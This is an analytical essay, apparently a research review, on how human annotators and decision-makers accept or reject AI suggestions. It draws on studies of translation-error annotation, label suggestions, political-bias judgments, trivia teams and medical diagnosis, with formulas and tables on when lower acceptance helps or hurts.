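Beck and colleagues recommend spreading planted errors through the task instead of putting them all at the start. Researchers could repeat their experiment, also recording the order of the tables and telling half of the annotators after each table whether the AI had been right. This would test the effect of feedback and whether any fall in acceptance is brief. A sample the size of the original would be large enough for both tests.

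## Whether annotators reject the suggestions that are wrong

The emissions annotators handled suggestions much the same way whether or not the AI had started with three errors. Whether that is good depends on whether they were deleting the false suggestions all along or letting most of them through. We can't tell from the translation study whether annotators rejected the wrong highlights, because no independent expert judged which of the AI's highlights were right. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding marks they had good reason to think were false.

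### False marks planted among genuine ones

The researchers chose one news document for each language pair and used all of its translations, 13 for English–German and 16 for Chinese–English. In every segment of every translation, they picked one or two words at random, avoiding any text in which three earlier human annotators had found an error. They marked these words as a major error of a random type. To make the false marks less obvious, they mixed them with the genuine marks of the translator who had found the most errors in that document. A document of average length would contain about 45 false marks for English–German and about 160 for Chinese–English.

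Professional translators then reviewed the marks. Riley and colleagues did not tell them whether a person or an AI had made the marks, so the translators' opinions about AI should have had little effect on the result.

The table shows what the translators did with the false marks, and with the genuine marks that they reviewed in other documents.

| Marks under review | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted |
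|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese–English** | | | |
| Planted false marks | 12.8% | 4.9% | 82.3% |
| Translator's own earlier marks | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| Another translator's marks | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| AI's marks | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| **English–German** | | | |
| Planted false marks | 24.8% | 4.4% | 70.8% |
| Translator's own earlier marks | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Another translator's marks | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
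| AI's marks | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% |

The translators clearly told false marks from genuine ones. They kept 75% to 79% of another translator's marks in some form, compared with 18% to 29% of the planted false marks. But Riley and colleagues had expected translators to keep almost none of the false marks, and the English–German group kept a quarter of them.

A few translators account for much of that, which an average acceptance rate would not show. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German, well below the averages. One English–German translator kept 78.8%. If all ten translators in that group reviewed the planted marks, the other nine kept 18.8% on average, which is still above the median, so at least one other translator also deleted too few.

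The planted marks are an imperfect test because some of the randomly chosen words may have contained an error that all three annotators missed. A perfect reviewer might have kept a few of the marks, but nowhere near 79%.

Other features of the test probably made its false marks easier to reject than an AI's real mistakes. An AI rarely marks words at random. Its false marks tend to fall on something debatable, such as an unusual word choice, so a reviewer can more easily convince herself that they are right. Every segment in the test also contained a false mark, so a translator who noticed the first few had good reason to check the rest. In the study by Levy and colleagues, clinicians reviewed more plausible suggestions and accepted about 20% of the wrong labels on properly highlighted terms.

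### A colleague's marks and an AI's

The translators kept fewer of the AI's marks unchanged than of a colleague's, but they deleted only about four percentage points more. Most of the difference is in the marks they edited. The translators often judged that the AI had found a real problem but got its position, type or severity wrong.

The annotators also deleted a tenth of their own earlier marks. People change their minds about borderline errors, so any review of an AI's marks will include some deletions that don't reflect distrust of the AI.

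An annotator could accept some false marks and still do better than she would from scratch, by finding more real errors. Riley and colleagues' translators did generally come closer to the reviewed human annotations when they started from AI marks. One measure of how close they came is F1, which summarises how far two sets of marks overlap:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here *P* is the share of the first annotator's marks that match the second annotator's, and *R* is the share of the second annotator's marks that match the first's. If one annotator makes 4 marks, another makes 8, and 3 of them match, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.375 and F1 is 0.5. Identical marks give an F1 of 1. Riley and colleagues applied the formula to individual characters and gave half credit where the annotators disagreed about severity.

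Starting from AI marks raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.43 for English–German and from 0.33 to 0.38 for Chinese–English, measured against annotations that a second translator had reviewed. Against annotations that the original translator had reviewed, F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.40 for English–German and did not change for Chinese–English. Agreement on which of two translations was better also rose, by between almost zero and five percentage points. The gains are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, but no comparison shows a loss.

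The likely reason is that missed errors reduce annotation quality more than false marks do. Even when reviewing their own work, translators added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 they had made the first time. In the version published in July 2026, Riley and colleagues say reviewed annotations are better mostly because reviewers catch errors that the first pass missed. An annotator who starts from AI marks gets some of the benefit of a second reader while doing only one pass. Both AI systems in the study were reasonably good, though, and Riley and colleagues warn that starting from a worse system's marks might not be better than starting from scratch.

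### Labels that depend on interpretation

A random word in a news translation is usually clearly right or clearly wrong. Many annotation projects ask for vaguer judgments, such as the theme of a conversation, and annotators followed suggestions much more readily on those tasks.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 online workers to label quotations from recorded community conversations. Their main experiment used 200 quotations from New Yorkers discussing health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people read each quotation and chose from 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either in a list of "suggested tags", in a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

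Without suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, it applied 81–87%, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

These figures give a rough value for *w*, the acceptance rate for false suggestions. Suppose the unaided majority was right, so that 40% of the suggestions were correct and 60% false. Even if the assisted groups accepted every correct suggestion, they must have accepted at least (0.81 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or 68%, of the false ones. By comparison, the translators kept 13–25% of the planted marks.

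But the unaided majority is an unreliable guide to which labels are correct. All five unaided annotators agreed with GPT-4's label in only 8% of cases, so there was often no firm opinion for the suggestion to override. With 20 labels to keep in mind, people may also overlook one that fits and recognise it when it is suggested. Some of the extra labels were probably reasonable, but the experiment can't show how many.

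The suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. In labels made without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination, with 4 cases. In the group that saw a plain list of suggestions, it had 19 cases and tied for second most common.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate than it was. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The second figure is circular because GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the labels used to score it.

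Ordinary attention checks would not have caught this. For their checks, Schroeder and colleagues used questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Participants failed 11.6% of them, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who saw suggestions and those who did not. Someone can pass a check with an obvious answer and still accept whatever the AI suggests when the answer is debatable. Similarly, the translators caught most of the garbled text but may have been less strict about a doubtful highlight on word choice.

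Annotators may also develop a habit of confirming suggestions as they work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image labels, attributes this partly to clear cases outnumbering ambiguous ones, which leads annotators to settle into a pace or lose focus.

### What people would have chosen anyway

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of people, so they could not see whether individuals changed their minds. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, recorded each person's judgment before and after they saw the AI's. For each of three news articles, the 124 participants read the headline and opening lines, classified the article as left, center or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and classified the article again.

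The reference label was the political leaning that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, assigns to the article's publisher. This label may not fit every article, since a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral one. But it is not arbitrary, because two trained researchers who labelled the articles independently matched it 90% and 82% of the time.

| | AI matched the reference label | AI diverged from it |
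|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 184 | 188 |
| Agreed with the reference, before and after seeing the AI's label | 68%, then 76% | 26%, then 18% |
| Agreed with the AI, before and after | 68%, then 76% | 55%, then 68% |

When the AI diverged from the reference label, participants' final labels matched the AI's 68% of the time, but in 55% of cases they had already chosen that label on their own. The articles that misled the AI mostly misled people too. Seeing the AI's label raised agreement by 13 percentage points. The fall from 26% to 18% is a net change of 15 judgments out of 188.

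Participants hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, which should worry an annotation team more. Among judgments that at first differed from the AI's label, a net 25% switched to it when it matched the reference and 28% when it did not. Confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases. Participants changed their minds on 20% of judgments when the AI gave a longer explanation and 8% when it gave a one-sentence explanation, although the AI's label also differed between the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles.

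Other people who made their own judgments before seeing the AI's also tended to keep them. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), Wang, Karwankar and colleagues had 18 people label social media posts as relevant or irrelevant to a topic before showing them the AI's labels. On average, participants changed only 16% of their labels that differed from the AI's. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments.

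These percentages have different denominators and come from different tasks, so they don't prove that deciding first protects annotators from wrong suggestions. But it would make sense, because someone who has already chosen a label has a reason to defend it, while an annotator who opens an item with the label filled in has no choice of her own to compare it with.

### Edits that stay close to the suggestion

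Records of annotators' edits are the usual evidence that they are thinking for themselves. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, collected such records from 18 university volunteers who labelled surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI had already drafted the annotations for half of the videos.

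The volunteers accepted 24% of the AI's segments unchanged. They moved a boundary in 65%, changed a label in 50% and split or merged 57%, often making several of these changes to the same segment. They deleted none. The acceptance rate was therefore between 24% and 100%, depending on how one defines acceptance.

The volunteers edited too much to have simply clicked through, but they may still have been anchored, meaning that they stayed close to the suggested segments even while adjusting them. On average, they moved the start of a segment by 1.4 seconds and the end by 1.1 seconds. An annotator could correct every boundary by about a second without considering whether the event should have been marked as a segment at all.

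Other measures suggest that the AI influenced how annotators timed events more than how they interpreted them. Annotators who saw the suggestions agreed more closely about when events started and ended, but the variety of event names they chose hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the suggestions as mainly an aid to timing, and note that a pilot this small could miss subtler effects on meaning.

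*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found a similar pattern, with more outright rejection, among linguists labelling the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role each phrase plays in it. The linguists accepted only 7% of the automatic annotations in full and discarded 20%. About two thirds of the finished annotations were edited versions of the AI's.

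### Human annotators disagree too

People sometimes keep a suggestion without agreeing with it, and they also delete suggestions for reasons unrelated to trust in the AI. The most obvious reason is that they wouldn't have marked the error themselves.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how well human annotators agree on translation errors. It counted two spans as matching if they shared at least one character, regardless of error type or severity. Even by this lenient standard, F1 between human annotators was only 0.51 on data from 2023 and 0.45 on data from 2025. Agreement was lower on minor errors than on major ones (0.33 against 0.45 in the 2023 data). The best of four language models reached an F1 of 0.44 against human annotators on the 2023 data and 0.31 on the 2025 data.

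An F1 of 0.51 means that if two annotators make the same number of marks, about half of each one's marks have no match in the other's. Translators who deleted every mark they would not have made would therefore delete about half of a colleague's marks. Riley and colleagues' translators, working with the same kind of annotation from the same year's data, deleted only 21–25%, so they must have kept many marks that they would not have made.

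Some of that is an annotator recognising an error she would have overlooked. The rest may be reluctance to delete an existing mark. The planted marks show that this reluctance exists, but the improved agreement suggests that recognition usually matters more.

Some disagreements concern only where an error begins and ends. In *LQM* (2026), which proposes a new scheme for classifying translation errors, two annotators reached an F1 of 0.82 when any overlap counted as a match, but 0.44 when the spans had to match exactly. In the translation study, such disagreements may have counted as rejections.

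Annotators also differ in how many errors they consider worth marking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares a new procedure, which uses highly skilled translators, with the annotations from the yearly WMT evaluation. The new procedure's marks covered 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations, while the WMT annotations covered only 21% of the errors found by the new procedure. A WMT annotator reviewing the more thorough set might delete a large share of its marks as trivial, whether a person or an AI had made them.

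Riley and colleagues' English–German translators, who worked on translations from the same evaluation round as Zouhar and colleagues' annotators, deleted 21% of a colleague's marks and 25% of an AI's without knowing the source of either. These rates give some idea of how many deletions to expect when annotators haven't lost trust. The 27% of highlights rejected just after a garbled item is close to these rates, which is another sign that the 16% rejected just before it is the unusual figure. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different annotation schemes.

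## Whether lower acceptance harms the joint work

The extra deletions after a garbled item could have made the translators' finished annotations better or worse, depending on which highlights they removed.

### The same fall with opposite results

An annotator handles a suggestion correctly if she keeps a correct one or rejects a false one. As before, *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, and *c* and *w* are the acceptance rates for correct and false suggestions. The share handled correctly is then

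H = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

These two illustrative examples use invented values. In both, acceptance falls from 84% to 73%.

| | p | c | w | Acceptance | Handled correctly | Best possible at that acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, before | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.583 | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Example 1, after | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.217 | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Example 2, before | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 84% | 88% | 96% |
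| Example 2, after | 0.80 | 0.8125 | 0.40 | 73% | 77% | 93% |

In Example 1, the annotator rejects more false suggestions and treats correct ones as before, so correct handling rises by 11 points. In Example 2, all her extra rejections are of correct suggestions, and correct handling drops by 11 points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with an even wider range. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

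*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. The last column of the table applies a simplified version of this idea, showing the result for someone who accepts the same number of suggestions but always keeps the right ones. In Example 2, this best possible result drops by only 3 points, from 96% to 93%, so the other 8 points of the fall come from poor choices about which highlights to delete.

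If a share *s* of the additional rejected suggestions were false, an 11-point fall in acceptance changes the share of suggestions handled correctly by 11 × (2*s* − 1) points. The fall therefore helps if more than half of those additional rejected suggestions were false.

That threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. If deleting a correct suggestion does harm *D* and keeping a false one does harm *F*, the extra rejections help only when *s* is above D ÷ (D + F). The usual MQM formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. If the annotator deletes correct marks for major errors along with false marks for minor ones, more than five in six deletions must be of false marks for the MQM score to become more accurate. In the translation study, annotators also gave each segment their own score, which a wrong deletion distorts only if it changes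 their opinion of the translation.

The threshold is also higher when the annotator chooses a label, because after rejecting a wrong label she still has to find the right one, whereas deleting a false error span is enough to correct it. If she finds the right label 70% of the time, about 59% of her extra rejections must be of wrong labels for her to break even.

### Missed errors and checking time

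*H* leaves out missed errors, which can be numerous. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, GEMBA (using GPT-4o) found only 44% of the errors that careful experts found in English–Russian translations.

Suppose a text has 100 errors and the AI marks 44 of them. The fall in *c* from Example 2 would lead an annotator to wrongly delete about 6 of those 44 marks. She could make up for this by finding 6 more of the 56 unmarked errors, or about one in nine. If seeing the AI overlook gibberish makes her search the unmarked text even slightly harder, the finished annotation might be no worse.

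Searching for errors takes time, though. The experts spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds in the standard WMT evaluation, and marked about seven times as many errors. A second group used the standard method but spent two and a half minutes per segment, and marked about five times as many. The groups also differed in skill, so time doesn't explain the whole difference. But an annotator who becomes suspicious of the highlights and has only half a minute per segment can delete them much more easily than she can find new errors.

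### Did the translators' work suffer?

Zouhar and colleagues write that the drop in acceptance "does not render the collaboration ineffective". Their evidence on speed, agreement and rankings compares averages for the whole task with the work of people who had no AI. It does not compare documents before an error with documents after one. The averages can therefore show that AI assistance was worth having despite occasional visible errors, but not whether the work would have gone better without those errors.

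AI assistance cut the time per segment from 58 seconds to 52, and the time per error span from 71 to 31. (Dividing the time per segment by the average number of marks gives about 32 seconds with AI but 129 without, so the 71 must come from another calculation.) The time per segment already includes any slowdown that the garbled items caused. If each of the 12 garbled items per 100 segments had added 50 seconds of checking, the saving without them would have been 12 seconds per segment instead of 6.

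The possible damage to the marks themselves was small. Documents had about three segments each, so roughly a third of the segments came directly after a garbled item. GEMBA marked 1.51 errors per segment, so an 11-point fall in acceptance on those segments means about 0.17 extra deletions in each. If all of those deletions were mistakes, the loss averages about 0.06 marks per segment over the whole task, or 4% of the 1.63 that annotators submitted. Even if annotators had stayed suspicious until the next garbled item every time, the loss would be about 10%.

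#### Agreement

Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores that two annotators gave to the same translations, and the scores that one annotator gave two months apart. They also calculated scores from the marks. These are the correlations:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, their own scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Two annotators, scores calculated from marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Same annotator later, own scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |
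| Same annotator later, scores calculated from marks | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The researchers attribute the annotators' higher agreement on marks to the shared highlights. They give more weight to the annotators' own scores, which the AI did not suggest. But annotators saw the same highlights just before scoring, so a shared mistake could influence those scores too.

A simple model shows that the same rise in agreement between annotators can accompany better or worse scores. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise. If two annotators' scores correlate at 0.38, each one's scores correlate at 0.61 with the true quality. If the AI reduces the noise until the annotators correlate at 0.53, their correlation with the true quality rises to 0.73. But if the noise stays the same and the AI pushes everyone towards the same mistakes, the correlation between annotators can rise to 0.53 while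 their correlation with the true quality falls to 0.53 as well.

Two comparisons with outside annotations favour the first explanation. Zouhar and colleagues found that segment scores were closer to a separate set of expert MQM annotations when annotators had AI suggestions. Riley and colleagues found similar small gains in quality. Neither comparison isolates the documents that followed an error.

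#### Rankings

Zouhar and colleagues also tested how few segments they needed to rank the translation systems in the same order as the full data. They drew 1,000 random subsets of each size, ranked the 13 sets of translations on each subset, and counted how often pairs were in the same order as in that method's full results.

| Segments in the subset | 10 | 40 | 115 | 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with AI | 84.4% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
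| Annotators without AI | 81.9% | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| MQM, no AI | 77.2% | 86.3% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| GEMBA alone | 85.7% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 98.9% |

The researchers estimate that 2,000 annotations made with AI give rankings as stable as 2,500 made without it, which would save a fifth of the work. But GEMBA did at least as well without humans. A method that makes the same mistake every time also scores highly on this test, because the test compares each method only with itself. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the AI-assisted annotators both ranked GPT-4's translations first. The researchers acknowledge this as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to produce the highlights.

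Rankings seem robust to changes in individual annotations. When the researchers gave a perfect score to every segment that both the AI and the annotators had left unmarked, all but one of the comparisons between systems had the same result. A few wrongly deleted highlights in the next document are unlikely to change which system scores higher. These deletions could matter more to someone using the marks to train a model or find out what a system gets wrong.

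### Does it help to be suspicious?

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau (2025) tested whether distrust helps people deal with an AI's mistakes. Their 131 participants classified 216 images, first alone and then in a later session with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45% in the middle third of the session, and then returned to 90%.

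The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told about half of the participants that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The paper's counts give these rates:

| | Told to be cautious | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (c) | 85.1% | 85.9% |
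| Wrong advice accepted (w) | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| All advice accepted (A) | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Advice handled correctly (H) | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The warning hardly changed anything. Peters and Scharlau also used d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. By this measure, cautious participants gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero. The warning seemed to help in only one of the study's four smaller experiments.

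Both groups would have done about as well by accepting everything, since the AI was right 79.7% of the time overall. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can perform well simply by complying with an accurate system. The participants did judge the advice, but their judgment helped only when the advice was poor. If we convert d′ to a percentage, assuming no bias towards either answer, they were about 84% correct in the first and last thirds, when the AI was right 90% of the time, and about 75% correct in the middle third, when it was right only 60% of the time. They had scored about 66% alone, although some of the later improvement may come from having seen the images before.

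Participants who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, so trust made them follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it.

*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that measured students' visual attention while they looked at correct and incorrect AI labels. Incorrect labels reduced the students' capacity for attention, and there was no sign that this helped them judge the labels. Noticing that something seems wrong may simply be distracting.

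Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants diagnosed a made-up disease from pictures of tissue, with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about some of the pictures. People who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Even so, people with AI help made more errors than people without it.

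The warning may have worked because of the task. The diagnosis depended on whether a picture had more dark cells or more light ones, which anybody can check by looking. The people classifying shapes and photographs had no such check and were wrong a third of the time on their own. Being told to look more closely helps people who can see the right answer, so it should help a translator more with gibberish than with a slightly stiff phrase.

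Earlier experiments by Li and colleagues (2024) on misleading confidence figures had a similar result. People given feedback and a warning that the AI was overconfident used less of its wrong advice than people given neither (the paper's "misuse" rate fell from 41% to 32%), but they also neglected more of its correct advice ("disuse" rose from 73% to 80%). Overall adoption fell from 70% to 46%, a drop more than twice the size of the translators'. The AI improved people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points without the warning and 8.0 with it, which was not a significant difference.

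When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, people gained about 12 points without any warning. The researchers conclude that the fundamental solution is to make the confidence figures accurate.

### Trivia teams that could mute their AI

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed how experienced players dealt with AI errors when something was at stake. Nine teams (23 players in total) competed in 24 quiz matches alongside AI teammates that other people had built. The AI's role differed between the two kinds of question in the matches.

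On the first kind of question, any player or AI could buzz in and answer alone. A wrong answer could lose the team 5 points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the clue had mentioned only a large-headed man with a multicoloured top hat. The answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

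Muting generally helped, even though it looks like an overreaction to one silly mistake. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The AIs were wrong on 29% of their buzzes and the humans on 20%, so muting an AI often left the question to someone more accurate. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too much. Most muting decisions came too late, after the AI had already had a chance to lose points.

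On the second kind of question, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions on these questions. The humans' first answer was right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's answer was right 59% of the time. The final answer was right 81% of the time, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers in hindsight.

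Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.5% of the cases where they had started out right, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.7% of the cases where it could have helped. Both rates are low, though they can't be added or directly compared because their denominators differ. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, however, teams rejected the other AI's correct answer 61% of the time.

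These were enthusiasts who discussed each answer with teammates, so they probably judged suggestions more carefully than an annotator working through a batch alone. But they show that people can stop trusting an AI with one job and keep using it for another. A translator could also stop assuming that unmarked text is fine and still judge each highlight on its merits.

### When a small fall in trust helps or hurts

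How far trust falls matters, as well as the direction. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose 30 cases with an AI's help, learn the right answer each time, and rate their trust after each case. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctor accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses at high trust and 8% at lower trust. But at low trust, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A fall from high to moderate trust would therefore seem to prevent mistakes, while a further fall would throw away good advice. (There were only about 20 doctors, and nobody assigned their trust at random, so the most distrustful ones may have differed in other ways.)

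A small drop in acceptance is probably harmless if it is brief and affects only close calls, and if the final product averages over many items. The translators' system rankings do average over many items, and the translators' acceptance apparently recovered within a few documents.

Lower acceptance helps if the annotator had been accepting many false suggestions, can recognise them when she looks, and has time to look. It helps more if she also starts reading the text that the AI left unmarked.

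Lower acceptance harms the joint work when the AI is usually a better judge than the person reviewing it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes legal review in which unaided people did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked. With the AI's help, they adopted some of its mistakes but gained more from its correct recommendations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers to hard questions raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right and had no significant effect where it was wrong. Someone who becomes warier of every suggestion in work like this gives up a large benefit to avoid a small risk. A fall in acceptance also does more harm if it lasts, as it did in the betting experiments, where people earned less for the rest of the game after a run of misleading answers.

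Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to correct trust as people worked. They showed the reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was low, which reduced wrongful rejections. Only when trust was high, they made people wait ten seconds before deciding, which reduced wrongful acceptances. Both methods relied on people rating their trust after every question, which annotation tools don't normally ask for. The researchers also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when it was too low or too high.
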